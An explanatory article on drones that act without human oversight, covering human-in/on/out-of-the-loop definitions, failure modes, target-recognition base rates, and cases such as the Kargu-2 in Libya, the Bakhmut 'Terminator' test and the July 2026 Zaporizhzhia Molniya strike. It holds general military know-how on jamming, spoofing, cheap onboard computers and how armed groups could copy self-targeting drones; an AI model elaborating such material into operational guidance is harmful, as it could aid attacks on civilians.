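# Unintended consequences of drones that act without human oversight

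## What it means for a drone to act without human oversight

A drone is an aircraft with no one aboard. Armies use drones for surveillance and attacks, and companies use them for parcel deliveries and light shows. Most are still connected by radio to a person who can control them. The operator is the person or organisation that launches a drone or is in charge of its flight. A growing number of drones can fly, navigate or attack without the operator's help, and when one of these goes wrong, there may be nobody who can correct it in time.

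"Without human oversight" can describe both an unwatched drone that follows a fixed route and an unwatched drone that searches a town for a target to strike. These drones fail in very different ways, so the first question about any accident is which decisions people had left to the machine.

### What a drone has to do

Every drone has to find its position, recognise what is around it, choose an action and carry it out. On a remotely piloted drone, people do most of this. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a typical Russian or Ukrainian strike as needing three to six people for each small drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Distance, hills or jamming (drowning out a radio or satellite signal so that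 the drone cannot use it) can cut the link, and then most of these drones fall or drift off course. This is why there is interest in software that can do the work on board.

A pilot tracks a drone's position by comparing the video with a map and checking both against a satellite fix. Without a pilot, software can read the satellite signal directly, and if the signal disappears, it can estimate the position from motion sensors or match the ground below against stored images. If the satellite fix is wrong, a pilot who notices a river on the wrong side of the aircraft will start to doubt it, but software with no second source to check against will keep steering from the wrong position.

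A person used to look at the picture and decide whether it showed a tank or a tractor. Software instead compares sensor readings with a general description of a type of object by its shape, heat, speed or radar signature, which *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross [ICRC], 2026) calls a target profile. Some profiles are simple, but others are part of opaque image recognisers trained on huge numbers of examples. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) explains that neither the users nor the developers can trace how such a system gets from input to output. It is therefore hard to predict which tractors the software will mistake for tanks.

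A commander used to choose the action, and could draw on information that a camera can't supply, such as a report that the truck on the screen is carrying wounded people. Software applies a rule that somebody set earlier, such as to attack if an object matches the target closely enough and lies inside a given area, or to fly home if the link drops. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) insist that machines only "execute processes" and never make decisions in a sense that matters to ethics or law. Saying that a drone "chose" its target is convenient, and fairly harmless as long as we remember that people built the rule and launched the drone.

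The pilot also used to carry out the action, steering the drone through the last seconds of flight. Software can now track an object and steer towards it after the drone loses its link to the pilot.

Military planners divide the same work into smaller steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Lundgren and Wood want people to consider autonomy separately at each step instead of calling a whole drone "autonomous". In their example, software that tracks a target a person has already identified raises far fewer worries than software that finds the target itself and then hands the tracking to a person. Both drones are "partly autonomous", but only the second chooses its own target.

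### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control describe where a person stands in relation to the machine's decision loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each important action before the machine takes it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no one can step in before the action is complete.

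The oversight these labels describe may not work. A supervisor may not understand what the system is doing, may trust it too much, or may be too slow to intervene. Wood and Rebera give the example of high-frequency trading, where no human could react fast enough. Supervisors also get bored. Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center whom Marchbank interviewed for *The unseen hand*, an article on automation in civilian drones, says that people monitor automation badly when little is happening. An emergency then startles them. A remote pilot also has less information than a pilot on board, who can feel the airframe shake and smell smoke.

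A sentry gun makes the line between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" seem unclear. Suppose a commander switches on a gun that fires at anything moving in a given zone, and can also switch it off. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, says the off switch does not put a human on the loop, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself and works too fast for a person to keep up. The right test seems to be whether a person has time to intervene. An off switch that takes ten seconds to reach can't stop a shot that takes one second. By the same reasoning, one weapon could have a human on the loop against a slow target but out of the loop against a fast one.

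Writers also disagree about which official categories the "loop" terms correspond to. *Warfare* equates "on the loop" with "semi-autonomous". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, equates "semi-autonomous" with a human in the loop, and treats a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous but supervised. The Just Security reading fits the American rules better.

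A drone's hardware doesn't reveal how much human oversight it operates under. The Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly run an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still makes the final decision on each target. The human is therefore in the loop by choice, and a different choice could presumably remove them without much change to the aircraft.

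### Pre-programmed, last-mile and self-targeting drones

A pre-programmed drone follows a route or script fixed before launch and makes few choices of its own. Some drones behave this way only in an emergency. The RQ-4B Global Hawk, a large American surveillance aircraft, normally has a remote pilot but carries a script for flying home if the ground station fails. On 6 August 2021, a Global Hawk had been in the air for 14 hours when its pilot's workstation locked up. The procedure required the pilot to cut the link to the aircraft, but the pilot did not, so the Global Hawk came home too high. It tried to abandon the landing, missed the runway and flew into the ground 6.8 miles from its base in North Dakota. The Air Force's investigators, whose findings Marchbank reports, concluded that it would have descended on a normal approach if the link had been cut. The script ran from an unsuitable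 starting point, and no software had misjudged a target or picked a destination.

Last-mile autonomy means that a person picks the target and software steers the drone through the final approach. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that carries its own warhead, worked like this. According to Just Security, operators piloted it for most of the flight and gave up control only at the final dive, when the guidance system could pursue the selected target even without a data link. The drone can still miss, or hit someone who walks into its path, but a person has chosen the target.

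A self-targeting drone carries software that selects the particular object or person to attack. One example, Israel's Harpy, has been in use since the early 1990s. It detects enemy radars by their emissions and attacks them, and its operator does not need to know in advance which radar it will find.

A single flight can combine elements of these last two. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, drawing on a New York Times investigation, describes a Russian drone that people directed to a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The drone counts as self-targeting because its software then apparently chose which object to hit.

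### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC calls a weapon autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, any sensor reading that fits the target profile can trigger a strike. The user therefore does not choose, and probably does not know, exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. Landmines fit this definition, but a drone that only navigates by itself, or that locks on to a target someone has already picked, does not.

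*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs how the military approves autonomous weapons, similarly defines them as weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, but the directive does not apply to mines. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

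The line between semi-autonomous and self-targeting weapons can be hard to draw when targets move after launch. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. If they do, software is judging which tanks belonged to the original group, and a weapon launched as semi-autonomous has arguably become self-targeting in flight.

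Lundgren and Wood accept that the standard definition is useful for setting very basic norms, but find it far too wide for most other purposes. It covers landmines, missile interceptors and armed drones that search for targets. Read literally, it even covers a propaganda chatbot that picks people online and "engages" them with messages, and nothing in it excludes a combat dog. The definition also describes what a system *can* do, so a strict reader could argue that a weapon stops being autonomous when it breaks down, which is when a regulator would care most.

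Stricter definitions create other problems. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any system qualifies, which made it easy for Britain to declare that it had no autonomous weapons. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states to pursue a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully, so the definition would make autonomous weapons unlawful before any legal debate began. They propose a minimal definition close to the standard one. Anyone using it can then specify, as their purpose requires, how much autonomy the weapon has, in which functions, and whether it is used against people or objects.

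CSIS, by contrast, wants a broader definition. It argues that lethal decisions are increasingly made in the software that gathers sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once, and that rules covering only the drones will miss this software. It is reasonable to examine command software, but broadening the definition makes the breadth problem worse, and Lundgren and Wood's function-by-function approach can handle such software just as well. That approach also suits the study of accidents, for which the official definitions are too narrow because they exclude delivery drones, which carry no weapons, and attack drones that stray across a border on a fixed route, which have not selected a target.

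### How such drones fail

The worst result of a military failure is usually an unintended engagement, an attack on a person or object that the operator did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense lists many possible causes of failure, among them human error, coding mistakes, lost communications, decoys and situations nobody anticipated. For drones, civilian ones included, the main kinds are these:

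- Wrong position. The drone's estimate of where it is drifts or jumps, and whatever it does next happens in the wrong place.
- Wrong recognition. The software labels a tractor as a tank, or fails to register a person in the flight path.
- Wrong goal. The software does what its instructions say, but the instructions do not match what the operator wanted. A sentry gun set to fire at anything that moves will fire at a medic without any malfunction.
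- Unforeseen surroundings. The drone meets conditions that its makers did not plan for or that its training examples did not contain.
- Deliberate deception. Somebody feeds the drone false information, with decoys or by spoofing (sending false satellite signals so that the drone miscalculates its position).
- Many drones failing at once. In a common-cause failure, one fault or disturbance, such as a bad software update or a single jammer, makes many drones fail together.

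The kinds overlap, because spoofing gives a drone a wrong position and one spoofer can mislead a whole fleet. The ICRC adds that drones in a swarm may show emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that arise from their interaction and that a commander could not reasonably foresee. It also considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy is trying to make them fail.

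### Why an accurate recogniser can still pick mostly wrong targets

Accuracy figures for target-recognition software can be very misleading. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a self-targeting drone passes over 1,000 objects, of which 5 are real targets. Its software recognises 95% of real targets and mistakes 2% of the other objects for targets. On average, it would identify about 25 objects as targets, and about 20 of them would be mistakes.

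| | Real targets | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in view | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Objects flagged as targets | 4.75 | 19.9 | 24.65 |

The software flags about 5 true targets and 20 false ones, so about 19% of its choices are right (4.75 out of 24.65 before rounding). If the drone attacks the first thing the software flags, it will be wrong about four times in five.

Yet this recogniser labels 98% of the objects correctly. It flags 95% of the targets and only 2% of the other objects, but there are so many more of the others that its false alarms outnumber its correct detections. If half of the 1,000 objects had been real targets, the same software would have flagged 475 of them and 10 other objects, and about 98% of its choices would have been right. A test on pictures of which half show tanks would therefore not reveal how often the software picks the wrong object where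 tanks are rare.

Even if the software caught every real target, the share of correct choices would rise only from 19% to 20%. That share depends mainly on the false alarm rate. For 95% of the choices to be right, the software could mistake only about one in 4,000 ordinary objects for a target, a rate about 80 times lower than in the example.

A human in the loop can stop false flags from becoming attacks. Wood and Rebera describe a recogniser that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A reviewer looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. On an autonomous weapon, the same mistake can become an attack that nobody can halt. But how much a reviewer helps depends on how many mistakes they catch. If a reviewer in the worked example approved every true target and caught nine out of ten false ones, about 30% of the approved attacks would still be wrong, and a reviewer who had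 come to trust the machine would catch fewer.

The other remedy is to change where the drone searches and what it searches for. The ICRC notes that militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. Few other objects there resemble a target, so even a crude recogniser may be good enough. The ICRC also reports that militaries are increasingly interested in using these weapons against a wider range of targets and in more situations. Over a town, targets make up a smaller share of the objects in view, and more of the other objects resemble them.

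## How armies came to launch drones with no operator

Israel's Harpy, a radar-hunting drone from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, meaning that it carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. The operator chooses the area and launch time, and the drone then selects a radar to attack. Radars are easy to recognise because they have to transmit to work. A person watching video would help little with this, because the drone identifies its target by a radio signal.

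A person might notice what stands next to the radar, but the radar's signal doesn't show whether the antenna is in an empty field or beside a hospital. The operator has to find that out before launch and hope it doesn't change while the drone circles.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Human targets are much harder to recognise than radars. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), by the law professor Hitoshi Nasu, contrasts the Harpy with the Kargu-2, a quadcopter that the Turkish company STM designed for use against people. The Kargu-2 uses machine learning to classify what its camera sees. Nasu points out that fighters in a civil war may wear civilian clothes, and a farmer with a rifle may only be guarding the farm.

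In 2021 many commentators asked whether a Kargu-2 had become the first autonomous machine to kill a person. The question arose from two sentences by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of the arms embargo. The sentences concern an offensive in spring 2020, when forces loyal to the UN-backed government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back Khalifa Haftar's forces. The Panel wrote that combat drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down and "remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with the operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

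Neither sentence establishes that a drone attacked anyone by itself. The "or" leaves unclear which kind of aircraft carried out any of the attacks. "Remotely engaged" fits a drone with a person at the controls at least as well as one without, and a weapon that doesn't require a data link may still have been using one. The word "find" suggests that the Panel thought the Kargu-2 could search for its own targets, but the Panel gave no date, place or victim for an attack in which it did so.

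The Panel was investigating embargo violations, so it only needed to show that Turkey had sent the weapon, and it named Turkey as the supplier in its list of illegal transfers. It also listed a Harpy without naming a supplier, so a weapon that undoubtedly selects its own targets was apparently in Libya too.

STM later denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Nasu says the drone can run under manual or autonomous control.

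Nasu thought the debate about a "first" robot killing was misguided, and was more interested in whether such a drone could recognise a soldier who had stopped fighting. Retreating soldiers may be wounded, unconscious or trying to surrender, and the law forbids attacking soldiers in any of these situations. Software might learn to treat a dropped weapon as a sign of surrender, but a badly injured soldier may be unable to drop theirs.

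### Jamming in Ukraine

Jamming was a major reason that armies in Ukraine turned to drones with no operator. Both sides jam radio signals so heavily at the front that many radio-controlled drones never reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Each army then needed either a link that would survive the jamming or a drone that could operate without one.

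Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. Their operators control them through a trailing cable, which radio signals cannot jam. In 2025 Russia also began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. It relied on these networks more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026. Ukraine put more effort into onboard software. In 2024 its deputy defence minister, Kateryna Chernohorenko, said the armed forces were already receiving several dozen Ukrainian-made AI systems. Both armies now routinely use last-mile autonomy, in which software steers the drone over the final stretch to its target.

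| Answer to jamming | How the operator's commands reach the drone | Who picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Through the cable, for the whole flight | A person |
| Mesh network | By radio, through other drones | A person |
| Last-mile autonomy | By radio, until the final approach | A person |
| Self-targeting | They don't, once the drone has left | Software |

Armies could therefore still have a person pick the targets, but jamming made every way of doing so more awkward. A cable limits how far a drone can fly, and it can snag. A mesh network still uses radio, which can be jammed. Last-mile autonomy needs the link to survive until the operator has picked a target, so it doesn't help if the jammer cuts the link before then.

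One remedy is to let the software take over earlier. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that recognition software used to work at about 300 metres and now averages 1 kilometre in combat. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 50 seconds to cover a kilometre, compared with 15 seconds for 300 metres. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can call off the attack during that time, even if other vehicles drive into view.

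Russia's V2U attack drone, in combat since February 2025, has no communication link to an operator. Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but none of the parts an operator would need to communicate with the drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat, and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* is a little more guarded, saying that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest. Russia began AI-guided test flights of a cheaper drone, the Molniya, in May 2026, and one of these flights killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia that July.

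A drone without a link also doesn't reveal its operator's location, according to Hindustan Times. Interest in such drones extends beyond Ukraine and Russia. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, which a military researcher said could plan their own routes when jammed.

Defenders who can't jam a drone can still try to fool it. CSIS reports that recognition software isn't fooled by some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but needs constant retraining as the enemy finds new methods. Fooling a drone may be worse for bystanders than jamming it, because a self-targeting drone that fails to recognise a camouflaged fuel tank can keep searching and attack something else.

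### What the hit rates measure

The best-known figures come from a CSIS study, which reports that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of a successful strike from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote the March 2025 study (Breaking Defense, 2025). At these rates, an army that needed five to ten drones for each successful strike would need only one or two.

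But CSIS also says that precision is "not very high", and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than on an exact point. A near miss that kills a bystander could presumably count as a success. The figures are good evidence for last-mile autonomy but very little evidence for self-targeting, because they measure how often drones get through and don't measure how often software picks the right target.

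Other figures come from people with something to sell or defend. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that adds target-locking to other makers' drones. It says the module costs from $150, adds 10–20% to the price of a drone and raises hit rates two to five times. If that is true, the drones used for each hit cost between 40% less (1.2 times the price for twice the hits) and nearly 80% less than before. Even if the company is exaggerating a good deal, an army short of money would be tempted to buy the module.

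Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes using AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. This figure counts strikes, so it would also rise if the army launched more of these drones at the same hit rate. The ministry tested drones that month by having them lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. It said a person still decides when to use the technology.

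### The case for cutting the tether

Supporters of removing the link between drone and operator call it a tether. CSIS describes it as the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. To fix it, CSIS wants a machine that can take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellites, and choose the target and method of attack.

CSIS also argues that it makes "both economic and moral sense" to send machines to the front and pull people back. When a US F-15E was shot down over Iran in April 2026, rescuing the two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. CSIS also considers waiting risky, because Russia learns from every flight of its autonomous drones. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," it writes. It wants American forces to start experimenting in their own training exercises.

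Nasu also compares these drones with artillery shells, which no one watches over at the moment of impact either. Long-range artillery fired at a whole area may kill more bystanders than a drone that selects only lawful targets, though Nasu acknowledges that this assumes the drone is accurate.

The rescue in Iran supports taking pilots out of cockpits, which remote control already does. Jamming is a stronger argument for autonomy, because where no link survives, a remotely piloted drone may be useless and the realistic alternative may be artillery. But this argument is hard to reconcile with another of CSIS's aims, which is to move people "onto the loop" eventually. A person on the loop needs a working link to stop the drone, and would not have one where jamming is bad enough to justify autonomy.

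### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Ukraine has reportedly run at least one test in which it sent drones to kill with nobody able to stop them. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* first reported the test on 10 June 2026, citing a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said.

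*Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, from the Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal, gives the fullest account. In about mid-2024, during a Ukrainian counterattack near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, ten quadcopters flew to a chosen area and switched to a "Terminator" mode, searching for targets and attacking whatever they found. People chose the area, the time and the number of drones, but had no link to the drones and no video from them after launch. People later checked the area with piloted drones, and Kokhanovskyy summed up what they found as a couple of soldiers and one truck.

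Nobody has published footage of the attacks. The claim that the autonomous drones killed these soldiers is inferred from what the piloted drones later showed, on a battlefield where many other weapons were killing people. The claim may well be right, but it comes from a manufacturer and there is little to check it against. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reported the test in June with the caveat "if true". Two months later, the same journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still qualified the claim with "if confirmed".

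The account also doesn't explain what happened to most of the ten drones. The two soldiers and the truck may account for three successful attacks or fewer. The other drones could have crashed, run out of power or hit something that nobody noticed. An army that flies drones without a link has no record of unintended engagements unless someone goes to the area to check.

The drones' instructions were about as broad as those of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving. Only the choice of area protected medics, prisoners and friendly scouts. *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN that draws on the technology site Ars Technica, mentions the same risks of friendly fire and civilian deaths. It adds that nobody knows how the drones compared with human pilots at choosing and hitting targets.

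According to 24 Kanal, the test was not repeated because Ukrainian rules require a person to make the final decision to strike. The rules apply even to the interceptors Kokhanovskyy is developing against Russian Shahed attack drones. Major Danylo Polozhukho, of a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the regiment's drones can lock on to a target and steer themselves over the last few metres, but that it doesn't use drones that select targets without an operator. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told the New York Times that in 2026 Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

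### What people still set in the Swedish demonstration

A Swedish demonstration in January 2026 used much narrower instructions. The drone was a low-cost loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors, with software from the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked the vehicles it found, flew to an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no communication with the ground.

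People still made several of the decisions. They set the mission's parameters, including the kind of vehicle to attack, and pressed the button to start. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, notes that the drone also relied on a map that a person had drawn. A pilot stood by to take over if something went wrong, which put a human on the loop during the demonstration. But the drone's makers intend it to fly through jamming, which would prevent the pilot from taking over.

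Scaleout's own account, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), describes what may be a separate flight, in fog and at −18°C. The software looked for three kinds of military vehicle and ranked them by priorities that people could adjust for each mission. If a higher-priority vehicle came into view, the drone could change targets without asking anyone. An operator who knew the priorities would therefore know what kinds of vehicle the drone might attack, but not which particular vehicle.

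Scaleout, which sells this software, calls autonomy a "prerequisite" where the enemy is jamming. It also admits that the fog made recognition harder for its software, and that camouflage and new kinds of target will make such software less accurate over time. A test range presumably also has few of the tractors and buses that a drone would meet in a war. By September 2026, NATO had not ordered the weapon. Its contribution was 100,000 euros of development money for Scaleout, plus training and access to test sites.

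### Cheap computers and who else can buy them

One of Scaleout's test drones used a small Nvidia computer that hobbyists can buy. It belongs to the Jetson Orin family, which starts at $249 and which investigators keep finding in Russian weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* lists the V2U, the Molniya, an upgraded Shahed and a cruise missile. Nvidia says that it sells these computers to students, developers and start-ups, that they are not available in Russia, and that it can't track them after sale. Used ones are easy to find through resellers.

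Export rules were written for other purposes. American controls cover powerful AI chips for data centres but not these small modules. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which 35 governments follow, restricts delivery systems by payload and range. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 participating states, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. According to Hindustan Times, neither covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it.

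Tighter rules might not achieve much, because so many ordinary parts already reach Russia. CSIS identified 705 AI-related components in Russian drones and other unmanned systems. Most were commercial electronics, and more than half came from companies based in the United States, despite sanctions and export controls. A ban broad enough to stop them would also affect many civilian robots, and it couldn't take back computers that people already own.

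The software can spread even more easily. A software update may be all it takes to turn a drone with last-mile autonomy into one that picks its own targets. This is also a problem for the governments discussing limits in Geneva, because an inspector couldn't see the difference from the outside.

Armed groups could copy the method, judging by the price and availability of the parts, though this is an inference and not a report that any group has done so. CSIS describes the Molniya itself as a "garage" project that civilian engineers and volunteers developed before the Russian state paid to mass-produce it. A group that doesn't care whom it hits can skip much of the work on training data and testing that an army must do to avoid hitting civilians. Police who rely on jammers to protect a stadium would have no control link to jam.

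## The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It hit the wall of a building beside the station and exploded. According to Censor.NET's *Ruscists attack Zaporizhzhia with UAV*, Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, wrote that evening that a drone had struck the station's grounds, killing two people and injuring nine, including an eight-year-old boy. A third person died later. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student who had tried to run from the drone, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

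Fedorov's statement did not indicate that the drone was unusual. Regina Kharchenko, the city council's secretary, counted nearly 100 attacks on Zaporizhzhia in the week leading up to it. Censor.NET also quotes her as saying that Russian forces hit a petrol station again a few hours after the strike. Seven weeks later, on 24 August, the New York Times published an investigation which concluded that nobody had been steering the drone and that its software had picked the target.

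The drone was a Molniya, a fixed-wing model that Russia builds from plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. According to 24 Kanal, it has a range of 30 to 60 kilometres and can carry up to 5 kilograms of explosive.

### What people chose and what the software chose

People made the most important choice well before the launch, when Russia began attacking Ukraine's fuel supply. Russian drones had targeted more than 150 petrol stations in two months, according to a Le Monde report cited by the Ukrainian news service TSN. For this attack, operators picked a station 14 kilometres from the front line and sent about six drones towards it. Somebody had loaded images of the terrain into the drones and trained their software to recognise certain kinds of object. The operators sent the drones without a radio link, so they could not change or call off the attack after launch.

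After launch, the software kept the drone on course, apparently by comparing the ground below with stored images. Near the station it searched the camera's picture for objects it could recognise, and investigators think it selected the propane tanks. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told the New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike", according to Tom's Hardware. The software's role was fairly small compared with that in the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, which attacked whatever they found in an area. This drone's operators had already chosen the petrol station, but the drone was still self-targeting because its software chose which part to hit with no human in the loop.

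Three news reports describe a steering failure in the last step of the strike. Tom's Hardware says the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, The Insider says it failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station, and the Ukrainian news site Glavcom says it caught a wall while manoeuvring. The drone may have correctly recognised a propane tank and then failed to reach it. The more common worry about self-targeting drones is that they will misidentify their targets, for example by mistaking a tractor for a military tank.

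It is also possible that the software never chose a target. A drone flying straight at a tank its camera can see should not normally hit a building, because the building would block the camera's view. The Molniya may have detected the tank and clipped the wall while turning towards it, since a fixed-wing aircraft needs room to turn. Or it may still have been following its route, with the tank hidden behind the building. In that case the drone crashed before its target recognition played any part, and a pre-programmed drone on the same route could have killed the same people. The public accounts fit the first explanation better, but they include no flight record that would rule out the second.

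The operators certainly did not mean to hit the wall, so this was an unintended engagement. But a drone that worked perfectly would have exploded against propane tanks at a petrol station with people around it. It is hard to guess how many people that would have killed. When a drone hit the gas module of a station in the same city in April 2025, it started a fire of about 20 square metres, according to Militarnyi's *Enemy FPV Drone Attacks Civilian Facility in Zaporizhzhia* (2025). The steering error changed who was closest to the explosion, and may have made the attack more or less deadly.

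### Whether a pilot would have done better

The 2025 attack used an FPV ("first-person view") drone, which a pilot normally flies by watching video from its camera. A human pilot could therefore get a drone to a target of this kind in Zaporizhzhia. TSN's *Пів тисячі FPV за місяць* reports that Russian forces sent FPV drones at the city 120 times in June 2026 and nearly 500 times in July. Jamming stopped some of them, but others were controlled through fibre-optic cables.

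A pilot who saw the apartment building ahead would have had a fair chance of steering around it, although pilots also hit buildings by accident. The chance would have been lowest at the end of the flight, because buildings can block a low-flying drone's radio signal and a pilot needs time to react. At 25 metres per second, a hypothetical but plausible speed, a drone travels 25 metres during a one-second delay.

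Flying around the building would just have taken the drone to the propane tanks, so a pilot would have had to call off the attack to save the people at the station. In 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, the Austrian colonel Markus Reisner points out that a human pilot can hesitate or choose differently at the last moment, even from far away. Image-recognition software reacts when it finds the pattern it was built to find, regardless of who is nearby. Bubynets was running as the drone approached, and a pilot watching the video might have seen her.

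But a pilot who sees civilians may still attack them. Human Rights Watch analysed 83 videos of Russian drone attacks in the Ukrainian city of Kherson, interviewed dozens of victims and witnesses, and concluded that drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians. The drones were quadcopters flown by people, and operators had posted some of the videos on social media. Human Rights Watch counted at least 30 civilians killed and 483 injured in drone attacks in Kherson between 1 May and 16 December 2024.

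A pilot would also have had orders to hit the petrol station, and seems more likely to have missed the wall than to have spared the station. Still, a link to the drone would have allowed the pilot or a commander to stop the attack after seeing who was there. Without one, the last chance to stop it was at launch, when nobody could know who would be at the station.

### How investigators concluded that nobody was steering

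The first clue was that the drones had no antenna for communicating with an operator. Ukrainian air-defence officials also said that none of the six or so drones in the group was transmitting. A drone flown by radio has to transmit video to its pilot.

A missing antenna doesn't show that a drone chose its own target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that a drone on a pre-set route doesn't need one either. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would also emit no radio signal, though investigators would probably have noticed the cable. The camera and computer don't prove that the drone chose its target, because a pre-programmed drone can use both to navigate without a satellite signal.

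The best evidence came from the drone's computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin. It was unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could view the stored terrain images and read the code. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. A drone that only follows a route would not need that information.

| Finding | Pilot on a radio link | Pre-programmed drone | Self-targeting drone |
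|---|---|---|---|
| No control antenna | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| No radio traffic | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| Camera, computer and terrain images | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Code for recognising and attacking kinds of object | Fits, if software steers the final approach | Doesn't fit | Fits |

Only a self-targeting drone fits every row. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the system a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. His description is compatible with self-targeting, because people can choose the types of object in advance and leave the software to find one.

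If the computer had been encrypted, investigators could not have told whether the drone was pre-programmed or self-targeting, because a silent drone with a camera, a computer and no antenna could be either. Nvidia could still have identified its product from photographs, but investigators could not have read the terrain images or the code. Russia can presumably encrypt the computers in later drones, which may make the next such attack much harder to explain.

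### How much of this outsiders have confirmed

Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, officials and specialists, whose country is at war with Russia. New York Times reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that both computers were Jetson Orins. This establishes the hardware in those two drones, but not their software or what the fatal drone did.

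The evidence linking the readable code to the fatal drone is weaker than many headlines suggest. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site, the drone's wreckage does not appear in the New York Times article. Meduza reports that Ukrainian officials said the unencrypted computer came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but The Insider says experts found the computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. If the code came from another drone, investigators had to assume that the fatal one carried the same software, which is reasonable for drones of the same model with the same missing antenna.

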